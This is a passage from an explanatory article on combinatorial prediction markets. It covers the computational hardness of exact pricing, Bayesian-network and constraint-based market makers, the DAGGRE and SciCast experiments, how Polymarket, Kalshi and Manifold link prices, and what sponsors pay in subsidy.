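2. For each condition, let a trader buy b log(2^N) contracts that pay if it holds. This multiplies the weight e^(q/b) of every world that meets the condition by 2^N.
3. A world that meets all k conditions now has weight 2^(kN), and any other world has at most 2^((k−1)N). There are only 2^N worlds, so all the failures together weigh less than one success, if there is one.
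4. The total weight divided by 2^(kN), rounded down, is therefore the number of worlds that meet every condition. Anyone could recover the total from the prices the market quoted along the way, so fast exact pricing would give a fast way to count.

Switching to a different formula may not help, because *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of market makers. But the proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out programs that price most realistic bets quickly or that allow some incoherence.

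The simplest such program estimates prices by sampling. Yahoo did this in Predictalot, a basketball betting game it ran in 2010, and sampling errors made the prices fluctuate. To stop players from exploiting the errors, Predictalot used separate random samples for the quoted price and the charged price, so some players paid a price far from the quoted one.

### Storing only the direct links

A better way to save work is to assume that most questions affect each other only through a few others. A Bayesian network shows this in a diagram, with arrows to each question from the ones it directly depends on. Suppose thirty yes-or-no questions form a chain, each depending directly only on the one before. Describing them then takes 59 probabilities, one for the first question and two for each of the others, instead of about a billion.

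Pennock and Xia (2012), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, work out which bets a market maker can accept without adding arrows to its Bayesian network. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe how to run such a market. Their program sorts the questions into small overlapping clusters, updates the probabilities in one cluster after a trade, and passes the change on to the neighbouring clusters. The computation grows steeply with the size of the largest cluster but only in proportion to the number of clusters. For eighteen of their questions, on subjects from Arctic sea ice to sardine catches, the network reduced the number of probabilities needed from over 200 billion to about 1,500.

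The program must also check that traders can pay their losses in every possible world, without holding more of their money than necessary. Suppose the economist raises the chance of growth given AI to 80% and also lowers the chance of growth without AI from 50% to 20%. Each bet alone could lose $91.63, but only one can count, so the program needs to hold $91.63 rather than $183.26. This reduces the cost of tied-up money that keeps ordinary traders from linking markets.

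The network stays compact by leaving out arrows, and each missing arrow is itself a forecast that two questions are independent once we know the answers to the questions between them. If nobody has linked a question about AI priced at 50% to a question about growth priced at 5%, the market also prices growth given AI at 5%. The three prices are coherent, but they contain the same odd assumption of independence that an analyst makes by multiplying the two forecasts.

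### Letting the market maker do the arbitrage

Another approach keeps separate markets, which are quick to price, and has the market maker look for contradictions between them. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) gives the market maker rules such as "the price of 'AI and growth' plus the price of 'AI without growth' equals the price of AI". When prices break a rule, the market maker trades against its own markets until they obey it. Suppose human-level AI stood at 45% by 2035 and 40% by 2040, which is contradictory because anything that happens by 2035 also happens by 2040. With b at $100 in both markets, the market maker would sell the 2035 contract and buy the 2040 contract until both reached 42.5%. It would make at least 26 cents, which reduces the sponsor's loss.

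The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of events in a combination, so the program generates them as needed by searching for the one that current prices violate most. The program can miss contradictions, but it searches separately from pricing, so each trade goes through immediately.

Dudík and colleagues tested the constraint method on the survey of 16,000 people before the 2008 US election that Wang and colleagues had used to study coherent averaging. They turned each probability estimate into a simulated trader with a fixed budget, who bought until the price matched the estimate or the money ran out. On ten states, with 33,147 estimates, they could also run the exact logarithmic rule as a benchmark. The constraint method beat separate markets at all but the smallest budgets. It had the best Brier scores of the three and roughly matched the exact rule on logarithmic scores.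 On all fifty states, with 365,997 estimates, the exact rule was too slow, but the constraint method again beat separate markets.

The constraint method's advantage over separate markets was greatest when traders had a lot of money, because a single overconfident trader could then push a price to an extreme. In separate markets the price stayed there until someone pushed it back, whereas the constraint method corrected it using the linked prices. The simulated traders never looked at prices before forming their estimates, so the experiment leaves out the learning and arbitrage that real traders would do.

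Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, try to remove all the contradictions. The operator describes only which whole outcomes are possible, and the market maker corrects the prices using an integer-programming solver, which searches for the best solution among whole-number choices. This is stronger than applying rules about pairs of events. In the earlier example of three events at 50% each, no two of which can happen together, the prices satisfy every rule about pairs, but a program that considers only whole outcomes would lower each price to 33.3%.

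The program builds a mixture of possible outcomes. The solver finds the outcome that would do most to bring the mixture nearer to the current prices, and the program adds it. The program repeats this until moving the prices to the mixture is certain to make a profit. Stopping early is safe because the program makes only trades that can't lose money.

Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 bets from Predictalot's 2010 college basketball tournament, in which 63 games allowed 2^63 outcomes. They compared their method with the constraint method, which it includes as a first step. These are the median improvements in the average logarithmic score:

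| Part of the tournament | Forecasts of individual results | Forecasts people bet on |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| After the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Once the solver could finish | 38% | 9% |

The gain in the last row is large, but it came late. With a limit of 30 minutes per attempt, the solver first finished an attempt after 45 games, when 18 games and at most 262,144 outcomes remained. A computer can list that many outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show that the full method works on problems too large for the exact rule. From the start, though, the solver quickly identified bets that earlier results had already decided, and settling them early improved the forecasts a little.

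### DAGGRE and SciCast

The US government's intelligence research agency, IARPA, paid for two public markets that used the logarithmic rule. DAGGRE covered world events, ran from October 2011 to May 2013, and added conditional bets in October 2012. According to Laskey and colleagues, more than 3,000 people made at least one forecast. On an average day, about 20 people made 80 forecasts on about 100 open questions. Hanson (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, reports about 300 users a month and $3,000 a month in payments to users, which did not depend on accuracy.

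Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. When it launched in January 2014, its market gave slightly more than a 50% chance that Amazon would deliver packages by drone by the end of 2017, according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014). A year later, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) reported in *SciCast* that the market had over 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day, or about one forecast per question every four days. Users mainly played for points. Small payments for activity produced sharp spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes did little. At the time, the team was offering $64,125 in gift cards over four months to the 150 most accurate forecasters.

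IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that SciCast was up to 40% more accurate than its benchmarks. That figure is from the best comparison rather than a typical one. It also covers the whole platform, so it can't show whether linking the questions improved accuracy. Testing that would require a second market on the same questions without the links. The forecast counts don't help either, because they combine conditional and ordinary forecasts.

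Even so, the counts suggest that most links got little attention. Eight hundred questions make 319,600 pairs, and 200 forecasts a day can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A market maker partly solves this problem by letting a lone specialist make a conditional bet without finding anyone to take the other side. But if nobody makes the bet, the price still reflects whatever the operator assumed at the start.

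Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues ran their constraint method as a live market on the 2012 American elections, as described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. A step-by-step menu let users build any of millions of predictions about the presidential, Senate and governor's races. The combinations users chose gave the team detailed information about the joint distribution of the results. This is good evidence that the method can run with real users on a subject where the links between questions are mostly geographic and arithmetic.

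### What Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold enforce

The largest platforms link some of their prices, but none of them runs a joint distribution across separate questions about, say, AI and growth. Their mechanisms differ in whether the platform keeps prices consistent itself or only makes it cheaper for traders to do so:

| Feature | What it does | Who keeps the prices consistent |
|---|---|---|
| One order book for Yes and No (Polymarket, Kalshi) | Treats an offer of Yes at 74 cents as a bid of 26 cents for No | The platform, within one contract |
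| Swapping No contracts (Polymarket) | Turns No on A and No on B into $1 and a Yes on C, when A, B and C are the only outcomes | Traders, when the Yes prices add up to more than $1 |
| Early return of money (Kalshi) | Releases cash when a trader's positions are certain to pay at least that much | Traders, at a lower cost |
| Linked answers (Manifold) | Lowers the other answers automatically when someone buys one | The platform, within one question |
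| Combination bets (Kalshi) | Pay only if every event the buyer chose happens | Nobody, except through arbitrage |

Manifold's linked answers come closest to a combinatorial market. Manifold's market maker uses a different formula from Hanson's, but when the answers to a question must add up to 100%, it trades in all of them at once. This links the answers within a question such as "who will build the first human-level AI", but it doesn't link that question to another one.

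Combination bets on Kalshi are products sold by trading firms, so their prices are imperfect joint forecasts. A firm quotes a price for the combination a buyer asks for. If two events trade at 70 and 80 cents, the bounds given earlier allow a contract on both to cost anywhere from 50 to 70 cents without creating a sure profit. A quote of 62 cents implies that the events tend to happen together, but it also includes the firm's profit margin. The sale leaves both single prices unchanged, whereas the same purchase in a combinatorial market would raise them.

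### Who pays, and who checks the links

Hanson shows that adding every combination of answers to a set of questions does not increase the sponsor's maximum loss, provided b stays the same. With b at $100, thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions can lose the sponsor at most $2,079, whether they run as separate markets or as one market covering all of the roughly one billion combinations. However, small trades would move prices a lot with b that low. Raising b to $10,000 would make prices harder to move, but it would also raise the maximum loss to about $208,000.

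Sensible starting prices reduce the sponsor's expected cost. If the opening table's probabilities for AI and growth (12%, 38%, 1% and 49%) are right and b is $100, starting from them means the sponsor expects to lose at most $102, instead of $139. But if the 1% outcome occurs, the loss can reach $461. A forum post, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, objects that the sponsor buys information which everyone then gets for free. That is why governments and foundations have more reason to fund such markets than companies do, and IARPA funded both of the large public ones.

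If the links between prices are wrong, the sponsor can lose more than the planned subsidy. Under the Metaculus definitions, a general AI system could arrive without any system having met the conditions for "weakly general" AI, so forecasts of 40% for general and 35% for weakly general are coherent. An operator who goes by the titles might require the weakly general price to be at least as high as the general one. With b at $100, the program would then move both prices to about 37.5%, and it would lose about $10 if general AI arrived and weakly general AI did not. Traders who had read the criteria could push the prices apart again, the program would repeat its losing trade, and the limit on the sponsor's loss would no longer hold. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, warned of a related danger, that errors in calculating probabilities could let traders drain money from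 the market maker.

SciCast users could add a link between two questions. The system required a larger minimum bet when the link would slow the calculations, which also discouraged frivolous links. Removing a link is harder, because the probabilities must first make the two questions exactly independent, and no trader profits from moving them there. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the operator could make the necessary trades and cover the cost, although SciCast closed without ever needing to do this.

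A shared market maker does not stop distant questions from locking up traders' money. If the economist is right that growth has an 80% chance given AI, and AI has a 50% chance, the bet in the first example has an expected profit of $9.64. But it may tie up $91.63 until the end of 2040, and over those 14 years that money would earn about $67 in an account paying 4%. The prices would be coherent, but the economist would have little financial reason to correct them. Platforms can avoid this problem by using points, which earn no interest anywhere, or by paying interest on the money they hold.
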